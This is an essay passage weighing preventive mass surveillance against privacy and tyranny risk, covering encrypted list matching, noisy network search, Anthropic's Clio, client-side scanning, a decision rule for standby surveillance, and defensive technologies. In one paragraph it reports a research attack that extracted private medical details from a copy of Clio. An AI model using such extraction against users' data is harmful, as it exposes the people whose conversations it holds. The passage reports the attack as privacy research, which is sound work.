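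The original program took nearly two hours to process 150,000 entries. Segal and colleagues' 2016 version took ten and a half minutes on three servers, so speed is no longer a good reason not to use the method. No police force appears to have adopted it. In 2025 a federal court in Nevada held that a tower dump was an unlawful general search, and it is unclear whether encrypting the lists would have changed the ruling.

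Police could also compare lists before a crime. Norway's security service had a list of 41 names that included Anders Breivik. An encrypted comparison could have shown the service which of those names also appeared in confidential customs records of weapon-part imports, without exposing any other importers. But somebody would have had to request the comparison, and the service did not follow up on the list before Breivik's attack.

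Comparing lists works best when innocent people have no reason to be on all of them. Suppose that, in a country of 60 million adults, each of three lists contains one adult in 1,000. If the lists are unrelated, the expected number of people on all three by chance is 0.06. But ordinary researchers also buy the supplies needed for a biological weapon together. If the lists recorded purchases of three such supplies, and 2,000 biologists had bought all three, the search would reveal all 2,000.

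Segal and colleagues designed a similar protocol for following chains of phone calls from a suspect, the kind of search the NSA ran on its bulk records. If everyone has 30 contacts, three rounds of calls reach 27,000 people. The phone companies keep their own records and supply those 27,000 identities in encrypted form, which took less than two minutes in a test. The agencies then decrypt only the identities that also appear on another list. The NSA could have followed links from suspects this way without building a central database of everybody's calls.

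### Searching a network with added noise

Even if police publish only the names of people they arrest, the arrests can reveal something about innocent people. For example, if police arrest a man soon after investigating his cousin, others may guess that the cousin's phone records led to him. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes a search designed to limit what anyone can infer about innocent people from such arrests.

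They divide a social network into targets, such as terrorists, and everyone else, whom they call protected. An agency can see who is in contact with whom, but has to investigate a person to find out whether they are a target, and it can afford only a limited number of investigations. For each protected person, the method guarantees that:

P(outcome, given her real contacts) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, given any other contacts)

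The "outcome" can be anything she might fear from the search. The factor e^ε is called the risk multiplier. If it is 1.17 and an outcome would have a 1 per cent chance with different contacts, her real contacts can raise that chance to at most 1.17 per cent, a guarantee that does not extend to targets.

The agency starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until it has found the whole connected group of targets, or cell. This stage needs no randomness because membership of the cell depends only on links between targets, which the method does not protect. To find another cell, the agency scores everyone not yet investigated by how close they are to the known targets, adds a random number to each score, and investigates people in the resulting order. The random numbers make it hard to tell whether a particular innocent person's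 contacts led the agency to the new cell.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on networks of film actors and scientists, with artificially chosen targets. The search scored each person by the number of contacts they shared with known targets, and the noise typically changed this score by about 20. When most targets belonged to one large cell, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary one. It fell further behind with several medium-sized cells, because it spent longer looking for the next one. When all the cells were small, both searches found few targets. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout, but it grows with each new cell found. At this noise level, its guaranteed limit after finding 14 cells is e^(13/20), or about 1.9.

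The guarantee does not hide anyone's contacts from the agency, which has the whole network, or spare innocent people from investigation. As Kearns and colleagues point out, an agency that investigated the entire population would satisfy their definition perfectly, because it would not need to use anybody's contacts. The method is also poorly suited to finding lone actors, as is any search that follows links from known suspects.

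### Leaving the watching to machines

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, software monitors everybody and an officer sees a person's feed only after an alarm. If an innocent person set off one false alarm a year and each review took ten minutes, officers would see about ten of the 350,000 minutes that person spent awake. Airport body scanners already work in a similar way. Early scanners showed staff what amounted to a naked picture of each passenger, until software replaced the picture with a cartoonish outline.

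Machine review protects people from nosy staff, but it offers less protection from the state. Officials can replay stored recordings years later for another purpose, but if the system deletes everything it does not flag, nobody can check what the software missed. People who do not know what triggers an alarm may also keep avoiding sensitive subjects. Machines also remove a practical limit on repression. The Stasi needed about one East German in 100 as an informer, whereas a government with good enough software would depend on far fewer people who might refuse or leak.

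Ben Garfinkel, who worked on the structured transparency paper with Trask, has made a hopeful case about where such technology could lead. He thinks technology has mostly increased people's privacy from their families and neighbours. Before industrialisation, whole households often slept in one room, and people with an embarrassing question usually had to ask somebody they knew. But people have lost much of their privacy from governments and companies, partly because these institutions have to collect a lot of information to learn a little.

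Garfinkel argues that AI could reverse some of that loss because software can process the data without anyone looking at it. Secure multiparty computation could go further. It lets several organisations calculate something together without any of them being able to read the data, provided at least one follows the rules. Estonian researchers used it to combine tax and education records to check whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate. In principle the technique works for any calculation, including running an AI model, so an institution might eventually provide its services without holding a readable copy of anyone's data.

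Garfinkel's optimism depends on these techniques becoming much cheaper and easier to use, and he expects AI to reduce privacy from institutions in the near term. He also recognises that his argument applies mainly to institutions that collect data because they need it, and much less to those that want power over people. Preventive policing faces a further difficulty, because no sign of an intention to kill is as reliable as the chemicals that let a dog detect explosives. As long as the software makes many mistakes, people will have to check its alarms by looking at the data.

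### Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the final output. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations to run.

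Grouping chats can expose abuse that is invisible in any one of them. Clio found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Grouping can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic staff used Clio to discover that the company's safety software was wrongly flagging requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

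Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Its privacy protections hide plotters as well as innocent users. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to particular accounts.

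In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. Police who received such a description would need to see the original conversation before acting.

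Experts disagree about how well the system protects privacy. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the three groups' results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the invented patient chats they targeted. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. Annamalai and colleagues want formal privacy guarantees, but Tamkin and colleagues say these are difficult to apply to written descriptions.

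### Making the watchers visible

The science fiction writer David Brin proposed an opposite remedy, "reciprocal transparency", in which the public can watch the people who watch them (Brin 1998, *The Transparent Society*). For example, if police cameras watch citizens, citizens could watch police stations (P2P Foundation, *Transparent Society*). After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Brin said that nobody could hope to hide information from elites, "but we can, and should, look at them" (*DAVID BRIN's transparency page*). According to a review on Econlib, Brin thinks liberty depends more on an accountable state than on a weak one.

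In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier replied that mutual disclosure does not help much when one side has far more power. A police officer who learns your secrets can arrest you, but you can do much less with his. Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers that markets, science and democracy all work better when the people involved know more. That is a good argument where voters and courts can punish officials for what the public discovers, but Schneier's objection seems decisive where they cannot.

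Preventive policing also limits what the watchers can reveal. Making a Panopticon officer's screen public would expose the bedroom of the person he was watching, and publishing a list of suspects would warn any real plotters on it. It makes more sense to publish how the watchers operate, including the rules they follow, how many searches they make and how many people those searches expose. Segal and colleagues similarly suggest that any process that uses the private data of people who are not targets should follow public rules, but that the details of a particular investigation can stay secret. Records of how the watchers operate exposed the FBI's improper searches for Americans.

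### Who controls the search

Many messaging apps encrypt messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them. Some governments have responded by supporting client-side scanning. Software on a person's phone or computer checks messages or photos before they are encrypted and reports any that match a list of banned material. In August 2021 Apple proposed a version that would look for known images of child abuse among photos users were backing up to its servers. It later abandoned the plan.

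In principle, client-side scanning is a good example of structured transparency, because the authorities learn about matches and little else. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by 14 computer security experts, argues that these limits are largely illusory. Users cannot check what is on the list, so a government could add lawful material that it dislikes. A software update could extend the search from photos to text. The scanner also gives criminals, hostile states and abusive partners another way to attack the device, while people who understand how it works can evade it. The paper concludes that client-side scanning is bulk interception carried out on everybody's devices.

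An intersection warrant is safer because a judge has to approve the lists and nobody needs to install anything on people's phones. But the cryptography would work just as well on lists of phones near three protests as near three banks. Trask and colleagues recognise this problem and say one must always ask for whom an information flow is "ideal".

Encryption does not make a test for plotters more accurate either. The computer screening in the earlier example flagged about 60,000 innocent people in a country of 60 million adults. If it ran on encrypted data, the police would see only those 60,000 people's records instead of everyone's. That would expose a thousandth as many people, but those flagged could still get a visit from the police. A judge could protect them by allowing the search to reveal at most 100 names, but the search would then stop without identifying any of the real plotters.

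A government that controls every agency with a key can also read everything, including data that people thought was safe when an earlier government encrypted it. Regularly destroying old keys would limit the damage, but investigators might later need the records this makes unreadable. No design can protect people from a government that refuses to use it. Officials in Xinjiang wanted to know who used WhatsApp or collected money for a mosque, so they had no reason to choose a system that would hide this. Even in a well-intentioned organisation, the protections may be optional settings, as they are when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules. A government that inherits such a system could start watching its opponents by changing the settings, whereas a government without one would first have to build a way to collect the data.

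## Whether to build the capacity before it is needed

A government without a surveillance system would need years to build one, and that delay protects its opponents if the government becomes oppressive. The same delay could be disastrous if someone discovered an easy way to kill millions of people. Bostrom therefore thinks it may be too late to start building the system once a threat is clear.

### The timing argument

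Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a popular blogger posts a way for anyone to turn the result into a weapon of mass destruction. Governments might have days or even hours to respond. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. A state that might need such a system at short notice has to build it before it knows what the threat will be.

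He also doubts that people would act quickly once a danger became obvious. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and, by his estimate, saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The comparison fits agreements between countries better than policing at home, where governments can move fast, as the US Congress did with the Patriot Act. But making billions of cameras and persuading people to wear them would take much longer than passing a law.

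Under Bostrom's compromise, a state would build a standby capacity to watch everyone and stop attacks, but would use only a small part of it until a threat appeared.

A standby system, built in advance but left switched off, is more useful than waiting only if the state gets enough warning to switch it on but too little to build it. With years of warning, the state could wait and build the system then, and with no warning, the system would still be off and would stop nothing. If half of all threats gave years of warning and a fifth gave none, standby would help with the remaining 30 per cent.

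A standby system might also fail when the state turned it on. People would need to have their tags already, the monitoring stations would need hundreds of thousands of trained staff, and nobody would know the rate of false alarms until the state had tried the software on real people. Regular exercises would reduce these problems, but they would involve watching people, so the system would already be partly in use.

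Bostrom quotes an objection from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, the system would be "difficult to dismantle", and their successors could use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom accepts that building such "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

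He replies that building a careful system in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a careless one from being built in a crisis. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. However, a frightened government could remove those safeguards and keep the surveillance system.

The years after 2001 give some support to the worry about crises. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the United States overreacted to the September 11 attacks. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear of Islamic terrorism later subsided, but the security measures stayed, and officials adapted some of them for domestic threats. This shows that hasty measures can last a long time, but not that a system built beforehand would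 have made the response milder.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to build the system if:

P × R × H > T × L + C

P is the chance of a threat that only surveillance can stop, R is the share of that risk the system would remove, and H is the harm if the threat came true. T is the amount by which the system would raise the chance of a lasting tyranny, L is the harm of that tyranny, and C is the cost of running the system. All six must cover the same period, such as the next century.

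Suppose that P is 5 per cent, R is 50 per cent, the two harms are equal and the running costs are negligible. The harms cancel out, so the state should build the system if doing so would raise the risk of lasting tyranny by less than 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The break-even point moves a great deal when a single assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable rise in the risk of tyranny |
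|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 points |
| The chance of the threat is 1%, not 5% | 0.5 points |
| Surveillance removes 90% of the risk, not 50% | 4.5 points |
| Tyranny is ten times as bad as the attack | 0.25 points |
| Standby helps with only 30% of threats | 0.75 points |
| Surveillance creates 20% more attackers | 2 points |

Nobody can estimate P well, because it covers only threats that supplier checks, vaccines and ordinary police work could not stop, and no known technology clearly poses such a threat. T is at least as hard to estimate. Researchers would need to know how often governments with such systems become tyrannies, and how many of those would have become tyrannies anyway, but no country has ever had one.

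R is harder to achieve than "removing half the risk" makes it sound. In the earlier example where everybody can cause a catastrophe, there are 20,000 attempts a century. Giving civilization an even chance of surviving the century would require stopping about 99.997 per cent of them.

Whether a dictatorship would be worse than a billion deaths depends mainly on how long it would last. One that fell after 20 years might be much less bad, and one that lasted a thousand years might be far worse.

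The running costs are the easiest input to estimate, but they are not negligible for the full Panopticon. At 0.9 per cent of world GDP a year, it would cost nine tenths of a year's output over a century. If a disaster would cost five years' output, reducing its chance by 2.5 percentage points would save only an eighth of a year's output on average. Counting lives as well would greatly increase the benefit, but assuming that costs are negligible is better suited to a much cheaper system.

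### Whether a tyranny could last

The best-known totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years. In a chapter on totalitarianism excerpted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

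Bryan Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarian regimes is succession, since the next leader may not share the old one's beliefs. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then risk falling dangerously behind freer countries. He therefore thinks the two main dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and movement towards world government, because a world state would have no free rivals to keep up with.

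Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent a century. A surveillance system could add almost 2.5 points to that in one century, a very large increase, and still pass the test in the worked example. But the example assumes that the tyranny and the attack would be equally harmful, which is hard to accept if the tyranny lasts a thousand years. If it were ten times as bad as the attack, raising Caplan's figure from 0.5 to just over 0.75 per cent would be enough for the system to fail.

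He also warns that people could use exaggerated fears of doomsday to justify a world government that turns totalitarian. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, likewise warns that efforts to reduce other global risks could lead to it in new ways.

On Caplan's account, a standby system in one country would be much less dangerous than a worldwide one, because free countries would remain as rivals. A national system could help with threats that a country can contain within its borders. But preventing the most demanding threats would require every country to take part, which would push governments towards the world state that Caplan fears.

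### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Surveillance could also help a regime survive by making resistance harder. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by local police and other security agencies.

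Simply comparing places with more and less police AI could make the software appear to cause unrest, because police buy more of it after unrest, and places that have had unrest tend to have more later. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest. They used an algorithm to search 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

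A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI, a fairly large difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result is not simply due to some local governments being keener on new technology.

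The study's main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it reaches the usual 5 per cent level when the researchers control for population. While the weather is random, police purchases of AI are not, and places that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found that neither police hiring nor local politicians' career incentives explained the result. They stress that they do not claim China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

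Two of their other findings bear on how surveillance might entrench a regime. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, which left fewer people who might refuse an order, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years. They also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's demand for control can make the technology available to others.

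Suppressing protests does not make a regime permanent. In November 2022, after the study's data ended, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned the policy within weeks. The police later tracked down some of the protesters.

Dictators face the same problem with false alarms as democratic police forces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts disloyalty will either miss real opponents or flag loyal citizens. Better engineering cannot remove the trade-off when real threats are rare, people adapt to being watched, and officials manipulate the figures.

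But a dictator can tolerate far more errors than a state trying to prevent a catastrophe. He can stay in power by scaring most people away from protests, even if he misses some conspirators and jails many innocent people. A state facing the apocalyptic residual may fail if it misses one person in tens of thousands. A surveillance system could easily be accurate enough to keep a dictator in power but too inaccurate to save civilization, so it is risky to assume that R and T will rise together.

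### Dangerous individuals and dangerous states

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for accepting less privacy in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good, since one person can kill many people in a moment but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many. Technology keeps raising the number of people one person can kill, while human morality evolved for life in small groups and has not adapted. They conclude that liberal democracies may have to watch their citizens more closely. They doubt that people have a moral right to privacy, because learning a fact about someone does not have to hurt them. In the long run, they hope for ways to improve people's moral motivation, including biomedical ones.

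Persson and Savulescu's argument works well against someone who refuses any loss of privacy, however many lives are at stake, but it is much less effective against someone who worries about power. Even if knowing a person's whereabouts does not wrong them, a government that knows the whereabouts of all its opponents can arrest them. Persson and Savulescu are asking liberal democracies to carry out the surveillance, so their case depends on those countries remaining liberal democracies.

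Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, thinks states are more dangerous than lone attackers. No lone attacker has come anywhere near killing 15 per cent of the world's population. States have come closest, as in the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years.

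Tabarrok argues that even a world government that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophes would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back technologies that might strengthen its rivals, and develop dangerous weapons for itself. A less sincere government could use the same powers to enrich a small group. A state that has the ability to prevent a catastrophe also may not use it. Tabarrok points out that states often fail to fix problems they have the power to fix. Most governments still pay wasteful farm subsidies, for example, because a small group benefits and lobbies for them.

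The historical record is good evidence that states can commit mass murder, but weaker evidence that they will remain more dangerous than individuals, because no individual has yet had the means to kill on that scale. If a new technology gave individuals those means, past death tolls would be a poor guide to which is more dangerous. Most of Tabarrok's argument also concerns a world government with almost unlimited powers. It applies much less to a limited system in a country with free elections and independent courts, although he could reply that such a system might gain more powers over time.

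Ćirković adds that repression can radicalise people. Northern Ireland offers some evidence for this. In August 1971 the British army began arresting suspected republican militants and holding them without trial, often based on outdated intelligence. Fewer than 40 people had died in the conflict that year before the arrests. Well over 100 died in the rest of the year and nearly 500 in 1972. Violence was already rising, so internment was not the only cause, but many historians think it helped the IRA find recruits. But those recruits wanted a united Ireland, not the end of civilization, and imprisoning innocent people probably angers a community more than collecting data does.

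The Chinese study found that surveillance reduced unrest. This does not contradict Ćirković, because fear can keep most people at home while a few become more extreme, and those few matter most when the threat is weapons of mass destruction. In a note, Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky, but he wants governments to try less dangerous measures first.

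Hammond is as worried about weak states as about tyrannical ones. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Free societies survive in the corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials unprecedented powers of surveillance or by strengthening private groups so much that the state loses its authority.

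In *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond expects that if governments adapt too slowly as AI makes crime and snooping easier, people who can afford it will move behind private walls. Neighbourhoods will buy drones and share facial-recognition footage, and cities will scan vehicles for contraband and sewage for engineered germs. His model is the airport, which passengers already accept as a small surveillance state. Private companies do not have to respect people's rights as governments do. Hammond also argues that individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments, because in the Middle Ages liberty mostly meant a lord's freedom to run his own estate.

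If he is right, a country that refuses to build public surveillance may instead get private surveillance, with fewer legal limits and run by people voters cannot remove. Many American number-plate cameras belong to a private company's network, which suggests that this is at least possible. The rest of his account is a scenario that runs past 2040, which he offers as informed speculation.

His argument also does not support the Panopticon, because a state can remain strong by collecting taxes, running honest courts and investigating crimes competently, without making everyone wear a camera. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, new ways for citizens to take part in government, and human oversight of automated decisions.

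### Making attacks survivable

A government can also prepare for attacks it fails to stop. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease and more secure software. He prefers these partly because they protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, and without giving one group power over everybody else.

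In the decision rule, better defences reduce P, the chance of a threat that only surveillance can stop. If they cut P from 5 to 2 per cent, the largest acceptable rise in the risk of tyranny falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1. Better defences also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, which surveillance aimed at finding plotters would not detect.

Defences against a contagious disease do not need to be nearly as reliable as policing does. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than two thirds. If cleaner air halves transmission and masks cut the rest by 40 per cent, each case leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out, although neither measure would be enough alone. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one case can infect 15 people, transmission would have to fall by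 more than 93 per cent.

Filters can remove germs from indoor air, and lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can kill them while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment, Eadie and colleagues released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98 per cent. Results in real buildings have been less impressive. In 2025 Shoubridge and colleagues reported a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes. On the main measure, the lamps did not significantly reduce respiratory infections, though another analysis suggested a fall of about 12 per cent. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere. To stop an epidemic, clean air would probably have to reach most of the places where people spend time together.

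Britain authorised a Covid vaccine in 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days for a new disease. If an outbreak began with 100 people and doubled every week, it would reach about two million people in 100 days and the whole world's population within 326. Even 100 days would be too slow for a disease that doubled every three days, unless other measures slowed it first. Political decisions can also undo progress. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020.

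Most disease tests detect only a known germ, so they could miss an engineered one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples and look for anything spreading unusually fast. The American non-profit SecureBio does this with sewage from several cities. This monitoring is also a kind of surveillance, but a sample that mixes waste from thousands of people reveals little about any one of them.

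In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used programs and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have become much better at finding flaws since then. That helps attackers as well as defenders, and a fix protects only those who install it. Hospitals and power companies often run old software that they cannot easily update or switch off.

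Tabarrok is optimistic about defences because he expects most dangerous inventions to have antidotes, and he thinks faster progress makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. But an antidote also has to be deployed, and a defence may have to be working almost everywhere, whereas an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, in one place. A vaccine that exists only in a laboratory on the day of an attack will not save the first victims. Faster progress could make this problem worse by leaving less time to install defences between one dangerous invention and the next.

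Hammond draws a similar conclusion about AI. He thinks speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope of avoiding heavy regulation and policing. But he warns that if companies release dangerous capabilities to everyone before defences catch up, they could bring about the surveillance state that supporters of open technology most fear.

### Threats without a defence

Nobody has a good way to protect a city from a nuclear bomb that someone drives into it, and Bostrom accepts that a good defense may not be possible. If such bombs were easy to make, people could spread out or build stronger shelters, but they would have to give up cities as we know them.

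A pathogen could also spread widely before anyone fell ill. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt distinguishes "wildfire" pandemics, which spread fast and visibly, from "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people before doctors notice. Good protective equipment could keep essential workers safe in a wildfire pandemic, but it would do little against a stealth one unless something like sewage sequencing revealed the infection early. Even early detection might not lead to a cure. Scientists identified HIV in the 1980s and still have no vaccine, although drugs now control the infection and can prevent it.

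Mirror bacteria may be the most worrying example. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from molecules with a particular handedness, and mirror bacteria would be built from the mirror images of those molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade much of the immune system of people, animals and plants. They doubted that existing countermeasures could stop the bacteria once they had spread through the environment. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, called on others not to create it.

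Governments can better prevent the first mirror bacterium by concentrating on the few laboratories and suppliers with the necessary skills than by watching everybody, because the scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade of difficult and expensive work. If somebody succeeded, anyone with a sample might be able to grow more, since bacteria can multiply. Preventing the first one is therefore worth far more than being able to monitor everyone afterwards.

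The case for a standby system depends on there being a threat that is devastating, has no affordable defence, and is easy to make from common materials. There must also be enough warning to switch the system on, and an attack must take long enough to prepare that the police can intervene. No known technology meets all these conditions. Hypothetical "easy nukes" would meet most of them, but an attacker might finish the bomb before the police could arrive.

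Governments could also prepare emergency powers that do not involve watching people. In January 2025, Buterin suggested building a switch into the specialised chips that run large AI systems, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency. The chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could not approve some chips while blocking others. A government could therefore misuse the switch to cause a worldwide shutdown, but not to single out its opponents. A standby capacity of this kind can be an alternative to mass surveillance when an attack depends on something scarce, such as computing power, but the switch would do nothing about a pathogen that someone had already designed.
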